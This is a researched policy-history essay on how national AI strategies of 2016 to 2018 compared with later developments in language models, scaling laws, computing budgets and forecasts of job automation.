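China's State Council completed its AI plan on 8 July 2017, so the plan could hardly have taken account of the research published around that time that later shaped language models. According to a timeline reposted on the Chinese-language site Wenxuecity (2023), Google published its paper on the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, in June 2017, and in June and July OpenAI published two reinforcement-learning methods later used for ChatGPT.

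The Chinese list also included reinforcement learning, although readers of the English version could easily miss it because DigiChina translated "deep reinforcement learning" as "deep intensive learning". In 2017 its best-known successes were in games. It was later used to improve language models, including ChatGPT and the reasoning models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an experiment that isolated its effect. DeepSeek rewarded a pretrained model for getting problems right and for setting out its work in a fixed format, without first showing it any worked solutions. The model's score on a hard American mathematics exam rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

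Both governments had also wanted systems that learn from several kinds of data. The Chinese text specifically calls for a unified representation of different media, though the English translation has "unified indicators". In January 2021 OpenAI presented CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with their captions. The model computes a list of numbers for each picture and each caption, and training makes the lists for a matching pair more similar. A photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" then have similar representations. Later systems that draw pictures or answer questions about them built on this idea. Of the research directions the two governments listed, this was probably the one that most closely matched a method that worked.

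The American idea of teams of AI systems returned in a recognisable form. In June 2025 Anthropic described a research tool in which one language model plans an investigation, assigns parts of it to several others and combines their findings. On the company's own test, this did 90 percent better than the lead model alone, but it used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Its central planner gives it the weakness the council had warned about. The council did not foresee that the team members would be copies of general models, which can exchange instructions in plain English. Much of the coordination research of 2016 concerned machines that needed purpose-built ways to communicate.

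"Autonomous intelligence" changed meaning in a similar way. The State Council used the term for cars, ships, drones and robots. *Large Models and Their Development Trends*, from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, uses the same Chinese phrase for a language model that plans a task, writes code and uses software tools to reach a goal.

Even handcrafted rules proved useful in a new way, as a check on learned systems. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Its learned network proposed proof steps in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step against fixed rules of logic. The council had put rule-based systems in the first wave of AI, though it noted that researchers still used some of their techniques.

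### Directions that contributed little

Quantum computing played no part in building the leading models of 2020 to 2026. Brain-like chips remained a research subject. In 2019 engineers at Tsinghua University used one called Tianjic to balance and steer a riderless bicycle, but the work led to nothing comparable to GPT-3. The brain is still used as a standard of efficiency. The Tsinghua institute notes that the brain's 86 billion neurons run on about 20 watts, and argues that language models should, like the brain, activate only part of the network at a time. Many models now do this. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. However, the technique goes back to work on neural networks in the early 1990s and owes little to the kind of brain research the State Council wanted.

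Knowledge graphs still help search engines and company databases, and some chatbots look facts up in them. But language models acquired most of their knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone entering it fact by fact. Virtual reality contributed even less to advances in AI than knowledge graphs did.

Swarm intelligence is harder to judge. The mass collaboration platforms that the State Council imagined did not produce the new systems. But companies trained their models on Wikipedia and the rest of the web, which many millions of people created, most of them without knowing they were helping to build AI.

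### Chinese explanations for the surprise

ChatGPT's success led Chinese researchers to ask why the country had not produced it. Zhang Zhihua (2023), who works on machine learning at Peking University, gave one of the more detailed answers in *Analysis and Suggestions on the State of AI Development in China*. China was strong in computer vision and weaker in language processing and reinforcement learning. Zhang thought there were several reasons:

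- A picture means much the same in any country, so Chinese vision researchers could keep up with the international frontier. Methods developed for English did not always suit Chinese.
- Vision had an obvious market. Language was harder, so investors undervalued it.
- Chinese internet companies kept their data apart from each other, and the quality of Chinese text online was poor.
- Reinforcement learning had succeeded mainly in board games. It also required more probability and statistics than most Chinese universities taught.

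This explains why being on the State Council's list was not enough. Officials had named both language understanding and reinforcement learning, but companies and students had better reasons to work on vision. Zhang is not a neutral source, since one of the recommendations was to strengthen the teaching of statistics. Zhang also noted that Peking University's statisticians were strong in causal learning, a set of methods for working out what causes what. Zhang thought it might lead the generation of AI after language models, but it had not done so by December 2026.

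*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) puts more weight on what Chinese leaders believed. In 2017 they saw AI mainly as a set of applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation, and did not yet see the potential of generative models. After Chinese companies came to dominate the world market for facial recognition, many in the Communist Party concluded that China had largely caught up with the United States, but they lost that confidence when ChatGPT was released.

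Other explanations are vaguer. In *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*, Jiang reports that a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences blamed a shortage of visionary leaders and funding. Liu Dongmei, of a state institute for science strategy, told China Daily that China had started late in AI innovation. But China had been early and successful in facial recognition, so a late start can't be the whole explanation.

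All of these accounts explain why an American company developed large language models first, but American officials did not foresee them either. In 2019 they too described recent progress as success on a series of well-defined tasks. A few people inside companies made the successful bet, which many of their colleagues doubted.

Outside observers also misjudged some things. In their part of the 2017 analysis by Creemers and colleagues, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster reasoned that a Chinese company with unmatched language technology might be unable to sell it in other languages, because the data were specific to one culture. This was sensible given the systems of 2017, but it aged badly once a single model could learn dozens of languages together. In the same essay, they correctly expected private companies, not government scientists, to lead China's AI development.

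### Whether governments should have backed industry's method

The American list can be defended on the grounds that it was never meant to predict what companies would do. The council meant to fund research that industry would not. In 2019 officials repeated that federal money should not be "unnecessarily duplicative of industry investments" (quoted in Rowe, *White House emphasizes AI in updated R & D strategy*). If companies were going to pay for large language models anyway, a federal programme to build them would have added little. On this view, leaving the winning method off the list was not a mistake.

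Public research can take decades to pay off, as neural networks did, so ten years is too short a trial for brain-like chips. Funding a variety of approaches also has value in itself. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, found that a number of senior Chinese scientists thought it unwise to rely on large models alone as a route to general AI. It describes large Chinese investments in other routes and warns of a "monoculture" in the West. Progress since then has weakened the case that language models were about to reach their limits, but a government can reasonably fund alternatives in case they do, even if it thinks that unlikely.

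However, the defence is doubtful as an account of what the drafters were thinking. No company had committed to large language models in 2016, so officials can't have left them out because industry was already developing them. The officials also didn't apply their own rule strictly, since their list included robots and AI chips, which companies were already investing in.

The defence also overlooks that a government can't decide how to fund what industry neglects without some idea of what industry will build, because that determines which gaps will matter. If companies are going to build networks too large for anyone to understand, the neglected work includes finding out what goes on inside them and testing them for abilities that nobody designed. The council did ask for research on explanation and safety, and much of it proved useful. But it expected explanation to be built into general systems.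 Researchers instead had to try to extract explanations from existing models, whose makers had not needed explanations to build them.

China's plan needs a different defence, because the State Council wanted Chinese AI to lead the world by 2030 and so had to care which method won. A fair defence is that the plan said companies should take the main role in choosing technical routes. DeepSeek did so with money from a hedge fund, and Singer and Sheehan credit its R1 model with putting China at the global frontier in early 2025. The State Council had listed reinforcement learning, the method that made R1 possible, as one of nine items in a box on machine-learning theory, but there is little sign that this is why DeepSeek used it.

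## Data, skills, computing power and money as limits on progress

The budget of a national AI strategy shows roughly what the government thought drove progress. Funding doctorates makes sense if AI is short of people, and opening up hospital records makes sense if it is short of data. The budget is often more revealing than the text around it, because money spent on one thing can't go to another. The British, French and Canadian programmes of 2017 and 2018 put most of their money into people, though they also gave data much of their attention. Only France gave a large share to computing power, mostly for a machine that had not yet been built.

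### Data trusts and doctorates in Britain

The UK government's *Recommendations of the review* (2017) lists Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti's 18 recommendations under four headings: six on skills, three on data, three on research, and six on the uptake of AI by businesses and public bodies.

*Growing the Artificial Intelligence Industry in the UK* (2017) first proposed data trusts, tested agreements under which organisations could share data safely. A hospital may hold thousands of scans that a company could use to train a tumour detector, but the hospital has little reason to trust the company, and neither has a standard contract for the exchange. The proposal suited the AI of 2017, when each system needed labelled examples of its own task and many of the best examples were privately held.

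Hall and Pesenti also wanted the right to read published research to include the right to mine it with software, as long as the result was not a product that "substitute[s] for the original works". That condition was easy to accept when mining meant searching medical papers for patterns, but it became central to a long dispute once language models could write articles. In 2022 ministers proposed letting anyone mine works they could lawfully read, for any purpose, but dropped the idea the next year after musicians and publishers objected. The dispute continued into 2025, when the government only partly agreed to a proposal for a copyright-cleared set of British media for training AI, according to BCS's *AI opportunities action plan a summary*.

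On skills, the two reviewers asked for 300 industry-sponsored Masters students, at least 200 extra PhD places, and fellowships to attract researchers from abroad. Only one of the 18 recommendations covered computing power. Under it, four public research bodies would coordinate demand and negotiate on behalf of researchers. This would have got universities a better price, which was what they needed if suppliers already had enough capacity and the only problem was their terms.

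Six months later, ministers and companies funded most of these ideas. The UK government's *AI Sector Deal* describes a package of up to £950 million, of which up to £603 million was newly allocated. The deal included £300 million for research in data science and AI, £100 million for doctoral training centres, and £93 million for robots in places such as nuclear plants and deep mines. There was also £406 million for maths, digital and technical education, most of which would have been useful even without AI.

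The deal's one new public AI supercomputer was a £10 million partnership between two research councils and the University of Cambridge. Companies promised further support, including supercomputers at three universities and a scheme to lend start-ups specialised hardware. In a 2018 UK government statement, the minister promised that the means would match the sector's ambition "in communications, in data and in supercomputer capacity". Communications got more than £1 billion, for 5G and full-fibre broadband, but fast broadband does very little to help train a large model.

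The skills programme moved quickly, and by February 2019 the UK government had announced 16 new doctoral centres. Data trusts moved more slowly. After a year there were three pilots, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in Greenwich. The pilots may have been useful to the organisations involved, but the companies that later built large language models mostly used text from the open web, without waiting for data-sharing agreements.

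### Villani's report and the French budget

When President Macron presented the French programme in March 2018, he named "talent, research, funding and data" as the keys to success, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. The list omitted computing power, although the report he had just received included it.

Villani (2018), in *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*, called data the usual starting point for an AI strategy. A handful of large companies held most of it, and Villani wanted the state to spread the benefit by treating data as a common good. Companies would pool their data, with the state acting as a trusted third party, and in some cases the authorities could force them to open it. Villani argued that France would not succeed by creating a "European Google" and needed another way for smaller firms and public laboratories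 to compete.

Villani proposed a network of interdisciplinary research institutes. An international jury would select them, and the state would fund them for at least seven years. Companies could pay to join and get advice from the institutes' scientists, who would also teach. Much of the proposal concerns paperwork, because Villani thought foreign researchers who encountered French bureaucracy would damage the whole system's reputation.

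Pay was the other obstacle. French laboratories were losing researchers to private companies every week, and Villani wanted to at least double starting salaries, while admitting that the state could never match the American technology giants. Villani argued partly that productivity in AI research "varies by several orders of magnitude" between individuals, but gave no evidence for this. If it is true, losing a few people can harm a country more than losing a large grant, and a civil-service pay scale that treats all researchers alike is a bad idea.

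Villani took computing power more seriously than Hall and Pesenti did, and saw that the productivity of research depends on it. The institutes were to have "virtually unlimited" access through a national supercomputer, built for AI and free for French researchers, and a package of cloud services from a European supplier. But Villani described work that needed thousands of GPUs as "fairly rare" and said the vast majority of applications needed a few dozen.

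That was an accurate description of French laboratories in 2018, but the rare cases were the important ones for the advances that followed. In May 2020, for example, Microsoft described a machine with 10,000 GPUs that it had built for OpenAI.

Macron announced €1.5 billion for AI over the presidential term. The research part of the programme came out in November 2018, and the French government's *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018) sets out how it is divided.

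| Purpose | State money | With partners' money |
|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | €200m | €300m |
| Attracting and supporting researchers | €70m | €80m |
| Cooperation, including with Germany | €115m | €115m |
| Computing power | €115m | €198m |
| Joint research with companies | €65m | €130m |
| "Grand challenges" in innovation | €100m | €200m |
| Total | €665m | €1,023m |

Computing power received 17 percent of the state's money, a much higher share than in Britain. The government justified this spending by correctly attributing recent progress to the combination of new algorithms, massive data and a large increase in computing power.

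About €160 million of this, half from the European Commission, was the estimated AI share of an "exascale" supercomputer, which performs 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. France was to invest in that machine, Alice Recoque, within four years, but the contract did not come until November 2025. Only about €38 million of the €198 million was left for everything else, including €25 million for support staff. The new supercomputer near Paris, later named Jean Zay, would have more than 1,000 GPUs, and Facebook gave $3 million towards its AI capacity. Jean Zay also served conventional science, so other budgets presumably paid for much of it.

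### Canada's institutes

Of the national strategies, Canada's relied most heavily on talented researchers. In March 2017 the federal government gave C$125 million to CIFAR, a research charity, for institutes in Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton. These formed around three pioneers of machine learning, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Richard Sutton. CIFAR had supported a group led by Hinton since 2004, when few other funders were interested in neural networks, so officials had a good precedent for funding exceptional researchers without directing their work.

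Canada's 2017 programme had no separate sum for computing power. When the government renewed it in 2021 with C$444 million, C$40 million of that was for computing power. By the end of 2023 the shortage was serious enough that advisers to The Dais, a Toronto policy institute, asked for an urgent study, which became *Qu'en est-il de l'informatique au Canada* (2024). In April 2024 the federal government promised C$2 billion for computing power, 16 times the cost of the whole 2017 programme.

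### What the three programmes paid for

| Programme | Computing power | Data | Skills and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Sector Deal, 2018 | £10m for one AI supercomputer | Several initiatives, no total given | £100m for doctoral centres; £406m for wider education |
| French research budget, 2018 | €115m from the state, mostly for a future machine | No separate line | €270m for institutes and researchers |
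| Canada, 2017 | No separate sum | No separate sum | C$125m |

The sums are not perfectly comparable, because an institute's budget may include some computers and the wider British education money was not specifically for AI. But they fall in the same order in each country. Officials believed that AI would advance where talented people worked on good data, and that computers were equipment those people would need, like laboratory benches.

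Some people at the time disagreed. In May 2018 OpenAI published figures showing that the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. That summer the investor Ian Hogarth predicted that countries would compete over talent, compute and data, in an essay that the AI Now Institute later described as prescient. OpenAI's figures appeared within weeks of the British and French announcements, but slightly too late to inform either. They were also ambiguous, since they showed that companies were using far more computing power but not what they were getting for it.

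### What ten times more computing power buys

In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published their measurements of "scaling laws". They trained many language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and plotted each model's loss.

Loss is the average penalty for predicting text badly, as in the training of GPT-3. A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−L</sup> for the correct token. Kaplan and colleagues found that, if they chose the best model size for each budget, loss fell with training compute C according to a power law:

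L(C) = (C<sub>0</sub> / C)<sup>0.05</sup>

C<sub>0</sub> is a constant fitted to the data. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or about 0.89. Here is the effect on an imaginary model that starts with a loss of 3.

| Training compute | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
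|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10 units | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100 units | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 units | 2.12 | 12.0% |

These returns look poor. Each tenfold increase in compute removes 11 percent of the loss, so halving the loss would take about a million times more compute. The result was valuable because it was regular. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could train a few small models, extend the line and estimate how good a very expensive model would be before paying for it, a forecast that few research projects can offer investors.

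The law predicts only a model's loss, and useful skills can appear suddenly while the loss declines smoothly. A version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got less than 10 percent of three-digit additions right, while the full version, 13 times larger, got 80 percent right. A government that had read Kaplan's paper in 2020 could have predicted that the models would improve, but not what they would be able to do.

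### The 2022 correction

Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to divide compute between model size and training text. For a tenfold increase in compute, they advised making the model about 5.5 times larger and using only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI roughly followed this advice with GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that size and text should grow together. Ten times more compute should go on a model about 3.2 times larger and 3.2 times more text, which works out at around 20 tokens per parameter. Their formula for a model with N parameters and D tokens of text was

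L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N<sup>0.34</sup> + 411 / D<sup>0.28</sup>

The first term is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never completely predictable. The others are the loss added by having too small a model and too little text. DeepMind tested the idea by building Chinchilla, which used about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters.

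| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens of text | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher had enough parameters but too little training text. Chinchilla scored about 67 percent on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60 percent. By the same formula, ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss to about 1.86. That would cut the total loss by only 4 percent, but the removable part of it by nearly 30 percent.

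The correction partly vindicates the governments that had put data first, because data was a tighter limit on progress than OpenAI had realised. But the shortage was of ordinary text, in trillions of words, while the British and French proposals were for sharing specialised records among organisations that each held a little. A data trust for food waste could not have helped train Gopher, but open access to books and articles would have. Of Hall and Pesenti's three recommendations on data, the one on text mining was therefore the most far-sighted.

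Later work changed the details more than the principle. Researchers who reconstructed DeepMind's data in 2024 got different constants in the formula but a similar balance between model size and the amount of training text. Companies now often train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, since a small model is cheaper to run for millions of users. Reasoning models added other ways to use compute, and OpenAI found that o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation on each answer. Reports in late 2024 that further pretraining no longer brought worthwhile gains turned out to be wrong.

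The curve also moves when researchers find better methods. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved roughly every eight months since 2012. At that rate, five years of new ideas have the same effect as increasing compute about 180-fold, which is the best argument for spending on people. But researchers need machines to find out which ideas work, so a laboratory of talented researchers with a few dozen GPUs can contribute only part of this progress.

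### Public money and private money

The National Science and Technology Council put US government spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.1 billion in 2015 and $1.2 billion in 2016. At that growth rate, it would have reached about $2.6 billion after ten years. Companies were already spending far more. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that large technology firms spent between $20 billion and $30 billion on AI in 2016.

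| Spender | Sum | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US government, unclassified AI research | $1.1bn | 2015 |
| Canada's first programme | C$125m | Five years from 2017 |
| UK Sector Deal, including industry's share | Up to £950m | From 2018 |
| European Commission | €1.5bn | 2018–2020 |
| French state, first phase | €1.3bn | 2018–2022 |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, capital spending | About $400bn | 2025 |
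| The same four companies, as expected early that year | About $650bn | 2026 |

The French state spent about €260 million a year in the first phase of its AI strategy, and four companies' capital spending in 2025 was more than a thousand times as much. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because capital spending includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and much of the equipment serves customers instead of training new models. Even if only a tenth of the companies' spending went on training and research, that would be more than a hundred times the French figure.

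Training compute gives a cleaner comparison. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, some 1,600 times more. If Jean Zay's first 1,000 GPUs had each run at 30 percent of their rated speed of 125 trillion operations a second, they would have needed about 14 weeks of dedicated use to train GPT-3 and more than 400 years to train Grok 4.

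The French plan of 2018 was therefore large enough for frontier AI in 2020 but far too small for it in 2025. A government that thinks it is buying equipment expects to replace it every few years with something moderately better. Nobody drafting a five-year research budget would have included an item that grew a thousandfold, and a finance ministry would have rejected one.

### Whether industry neglected long-term research

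The National Science and Technology Council did not expect public money to exceed private money. It thought companies would be "the main engine of progress on AI" but would underinvest in basic research, which has a long horizon and aims only to extend knowledge, because everyone benefits from research that one company pays for. The council cited studies suggesting that total spending on research and development was between a quarter and a half of the level that would be best for economic growth. It therefore recommended that federal agencies prioritize basic and long-term AI research, areas "where the private sector is not likely to invest".

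The council's prediction that companies would avoid "long-term, high-risk" work was mostly wrong for AI companies. DeepMind and OpenAI spent years on research with no clear product, and their backers kept funding them through very large losses. OpenAI built GPT-3 at more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 to see what would happen. AI companies also funded much of the council's own list, including AI chips and systems that combine text with images, but they put much less into brain-like processors and the theory of why machine learning works. They fund research on safety and on what goes on inside models, but it is a small part of their spending.

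The council's argument holds up better as economics. The council compared private spending with the amount that would be best for society, so higher spending alone doesn't refute the argument, because the best amount may have risen too. The mechanism was certainly real. Google paid for the research behind the Transformer and published it in 2017, and OpenAI then used it to build the GPT models that became Google's main competition. Companies learned from this, and when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the compute it had used.

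Secrecy lets a company keep more of the return on its research, but it leaves everyone else with less of the knowledge that made basic research worth subsidising. The council was right to worry about a gap between private and public benefit, but it mistakenly assumed that the gap would keep companies from doing the research.

### What auditors and reviewers found

France has examined its programme most thoroughly. The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, published an evaluation of the research and higher-education part in April 2023. The plan's initial public budget was €1.527 billion for 2018 to 2022, according to SCAI's *Report of the Cour des Comptes on the national research strategy* (2023), a notice from the Sorbonne's AI centre. The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) puts the state's final spending at €1.3 billion and describes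 the tracking of the money as patchy. Choiseul France's *Une IA à la française* (2024), a think tank's review, gives €1.8 billion for the same phase. The half-billion-euro gap between these two estimates makes it hard to work out what any part of the programme achieved.

The auditors thought the first phase had done well in its main aims. It created research centres of excellence, opened computing facilities that the auditors called indispensable, and supported start-ups. It did much less to spread AI through the economy and public services, and hardly addressed training outside specialist courses.

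They found that officials had not anticipated generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, when the government announced the second phase in November 2021, although GPT-3 was already a year and a half old. Officials had to move money towards it after ChatGPT appeared. The second phase came to €1.1 billion, a third less than first promised. The state had spent only 35 percent of that by the end of June 2025, so a shortage of money can't have been the whole problem.

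After ChatGPT's release, advisers to ministers ranked the inputs differently. In March 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Commission, a panel set up by Macron, asked for a €10 billion investment fund, a tax credit for training models on French machines, and steps to make France "a major location for computing power". The panel called sovereign computing "a prerequisite for strategic autonomy" in a chapter heading of its full report, which is on the French government's website. The proposals would have cost about €27 billion over five years, according to Research Professional News' *Government committee recommends rewriting civil service rules for AI specialists*. They included an exemption from civil-service rules so that public laboratories could pay AI researchers more, much as Villani had asked six years before.

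The French state spent much less than €27 billion. The Sénat puts the cost of the national strategy at €2.4 billion, and the government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) puts it at over €2.5 billion since 2018. In February 2025 Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, nearly all of it from private and foreign investors and much of it for data centres. Valentin's written question to the minister, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, contrasts that figure with the auditors' findings. The contrast is fair, since the €109 billion is about 45 times what the state had spent and consists of pledges.

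Britain's reassessment was mainly about computing power. In March 2023 an independent review led by the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani found that the country had 1.3 percent of the world's supercomputing capacity and none of the 25 fastest machines. It recommended building an exascale computer and immediately providing researchers with 3,000 of the best AI chips. The government exceeded that number with Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in July 2025 and has more than 5,000 chips. It cost £225 million, over twenty times as much as the Cambridge partnership of 2018.

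British governments accepted that computing power mattered but found it hard to pay for. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of spending its predecessor had promised, including the exascale machine in Edinburgh. In January 2025 it accepted the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, which called for at least twenty times more public AI computing by 2030. In June 2025 it revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million. The plan still included data and skills. Ministers promised a National Data Library, and BCS reports that they agreed to measure the skills gap and help universities produce more AI graduates.

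### Early spending that paid off

The Jean Zay supercomputer is the strongest evidence in favour of the French programme. Between March and July 2022, BigScience, a volunteer project of more than a thousand researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, used it to train BLOOM, an open language model covering 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters, one billion more than GPT-3, and its training occupied 384 GPUs for nearly four months. BigScience valued the computing time at about €3 million, a small sum for a model that anyone could download and study when OpenAI had not released GPT-3's parameters.

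BLOOM was trained on newer chips that the operators had added to Jean Zay after the 2018 purchase, so the decision to keep extending the machine mattered as much as the decision to build it. The timing was also unlucky, because training began 18 days before DeepMind published its correction and followed the old rule of about two tokens per parameter. BLOOM came out two years after GPT-3, used roughly the same compute, and did somewhat worse on English tests. Public money had put France in a good position slightly behind the frontier, which is useful for research and teaching but is not what Macron had meant by making France a leader.

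The results of the French strategy's emphasis on talent are harder to judge. The Cour des comptes found only one French company working on generative models at the start of 2023 and around ten soon afterwards. The best known is Mistral AI, which three French researchers founded in April 2023. One of them, Arthur Mensch, had worked on Chinchilla at DeepMind, and the other two had worked on language models at Meta's laboratory in Paris. All three had finished most of their education before the 2018 strategy could have affected it. They were the kind of researchers Villani complained of losing to foreign companies, and they brought to Mistral skills they could not have learned in a French public laboratory, because none had the necessary computing power.

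A defender of the early strategies could also argue that skill may have been the scarce input after all, because a small team in China got far with little money. In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million in computing time, far less than American companies were thought to spend on comparable models. The French government records that the prime minister, François Bayrou, wrote in February 2025 that this "Chinese meteorite" had restarted the race.

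The figure leaves out the earlier experiments, the salaries and the thousands of chips that the company had to own before it could start. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the problem was the American ban on exporting advanced chips, and that money had never been the problem.

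## Which tasks and jobs would be automated first

Governments had to decide which workers to prepare for AI, so they had to guess which tasks it would be able to do first. American officials thought it would start with the lowest-paid jobs. In its December 2016 report, the Executive Office of the President forecast that AI would continue a trend that computers had started decades earlier, taking over routine work and making well-educated people more productive.

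### The American forecast

The Council of Economic Advisers grouped occupations by median hourly wage and calculated how much pressure each group would face from automation.

| Median hourly wage in 2010 | Figure for automation |
|---|---|
| Less than $20 | 83% |
| $20 to $40 | 31% |
| More than $40 | 4% |

The report's text describes these percentages as shares of jobs, but the chart's axis is labeled "median probability of automation". The council's chair had used the same numbers that July in a speech, *Is This Time Different?* (Furman 2016), in a chart whose title mentions only probability. So the 83 percent probably means that a typical low-paid job had an 83 percent chance of being automatable, not that 83 percent of low-paid jobs were in danger. Furman called the estimates behind the chart a "plausible but admittedly highly uncertain guess", but the December report did not include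 this warning.

The estimated share of American workers in highly automatable jobs fell just as steeply with education, from 44 percent of those who had not finished high school to 19 percent of those with only a high-school diploma and 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree.

The Executive Office of the President named few specific jobs. In its online summary, it wrote that drivers and cashiers, at a minimum, were likely to lose their jobs or see them reorganised. It expected automation to affect housecleaners later than drivers. Both jobs involve navigating a cluttered environment, but a car has a definite destination and a set of rules, while "clean the house" is a vague instruction. The office expected work that needed creativity, social skills, general knowledge or nimble hands to thrive, and thought there might be a great need for software developers.

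Furman did not expect mass unemployment. He was more worried that people would keep their jobs only by accepting lower pay, as many already had. Full-time workers with a high-school diploma earned over 80 percent as much as college graduates in 1975, but less than 60 percent as much by 2014.

### How two researchers arrived at 47 percent

The wage figures, and the upper end of the range of 9 to 47 percent of jobs, came from Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*. The two Oxford researchers worked in four steps:

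1. With a group of machine-learning specialists, they labelled 70 occupations by hand, giving a 1 to those they thought fully automatable and a 0 to the rest. They chose the occupations they were most confident about.
2. They described 702 occupations using nine scores from a US Labor Department database. The scores covered three "bottlenecks", or abilities that machines lacked: perception and manipulation (such as finger dexterity), creativity (such as originality) and social intelligence (such as negotiation).
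3. They trained a statistical model to find the relationship between the nine scores and their labels, and then used it to rate all 702 occupations.
4. They added up the employment in every occupation with a probability above 70 percent.

The model gives each occupation a score f, and converts it to a probability with the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−f</sup>)

A score of 0 means even odds, and the 70 percent threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.85. On this measure, 47 percent of American employment was at high risk, 19 percent at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

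Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of their labels and using it to predict the other half. It scored 0.894, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the test only shows that they had labelled occupations consistently. If specialists wrongly believed that machines could not do creative work, a good model would repeat the mistake across hundreds of occupations.

They also predicted that computers would first replace most workers in transport, factories and offices, as well as many in sales and services. Automation would then slow during a "technological plateau" while engineers improved the dexterity of machines. This slowdown would protect mechanics and repairers for a time. Creative and social work would be automated last.

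Frey and Osborne estimated what machines could technically do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not try to predict how many jobs would disappear. Politicians and journalists often ignored this distinction. Frey and Osborne's scores were no better than older measures of how routine a job was at predicting which American occupations would shrink between 2013 and 2018.

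### Why the OECD's figure was only 9 percent

The lower estimate came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, written for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. They objected that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that the tasks within an occupation vary between workplaces. They used an international survey in which people reported what they did at work to estimate how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities related to workers' tasks and to characteristics such as education and pay. They then calculated a new probability for each worker.

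For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks' work a 98 percent chance of being automatable, so their method counts all of these clerks as high-risk. But Arntz and colleagues found that only 24 percent of them did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. The other 76 percent had at least some tasks that the researchers considered hard to automate, which lowers their probability under Arntz and colleagues' method. The 24 percent were not necessarily all at high risk, since other tasks count too. The contrast was even greater for shop salespeople, who had a 92 percent probability under Frey and Osborne's method, although only 4 percent of them worked without group work or face-to-face contact.

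The objection about tasks is sound, but it may not explain the whole drop from 47 to 9 percent. This kind of statistical model tends to pull extreme values towards the middle, and both studies classed jobs as high risk only if their probability of automation was above 70 percent. If five jobs have a probability of 95 percent and five have 5 percent, half are at high risk. If a new model moves them to 65 and 35 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but none are at high risk.

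The two studies were also less independent than the gap between their estimates suggests. Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so they relied on the same specialists' judgement of which tasks would be difficult for machines. The Executive Office of the President presented the estimates as the two ends of a debate, but the debate was about how to count jobs. Both studies assumed that creative and social tasks would be hard to automate, and that assumption proved weak.

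### The Chinese and French lists

In China and France, officials mostly discussed which industries should adopt AI, and said less about which workers it would replace.

| Document | Early areas for AI | Work most likely to change | Work that would gain or remain human |
|---|---|---|---|
| US December report | Driving, shop checkouts | Routine and lower-paid jobs | Creative, social and dexterous work; software development |
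| China's 2017 plan | Manufacturing, farming, logistics, finance, commerce, household goods | Repetitive and dangerous tasks | Individual creativity |
| Villani report | Health, transport, environment, defence and security | Low-skilled manual jobs, some office and service work | Creativity, social skills, dexterity, problem-solving |

A list of priority industries is only weak evidence of what a government expected to happen first. Villani left out banking and insurance because companies there were already investing in AI and did not want the state involved. China's State Council named so many industries that it barely ranked them. According to DigiChina's translation, it also wanted AI in hospitals, schools and courts, where the software would analyse cases and read legal documents. The Chinese plan therefore covered skilled office work as well as factories and farms.

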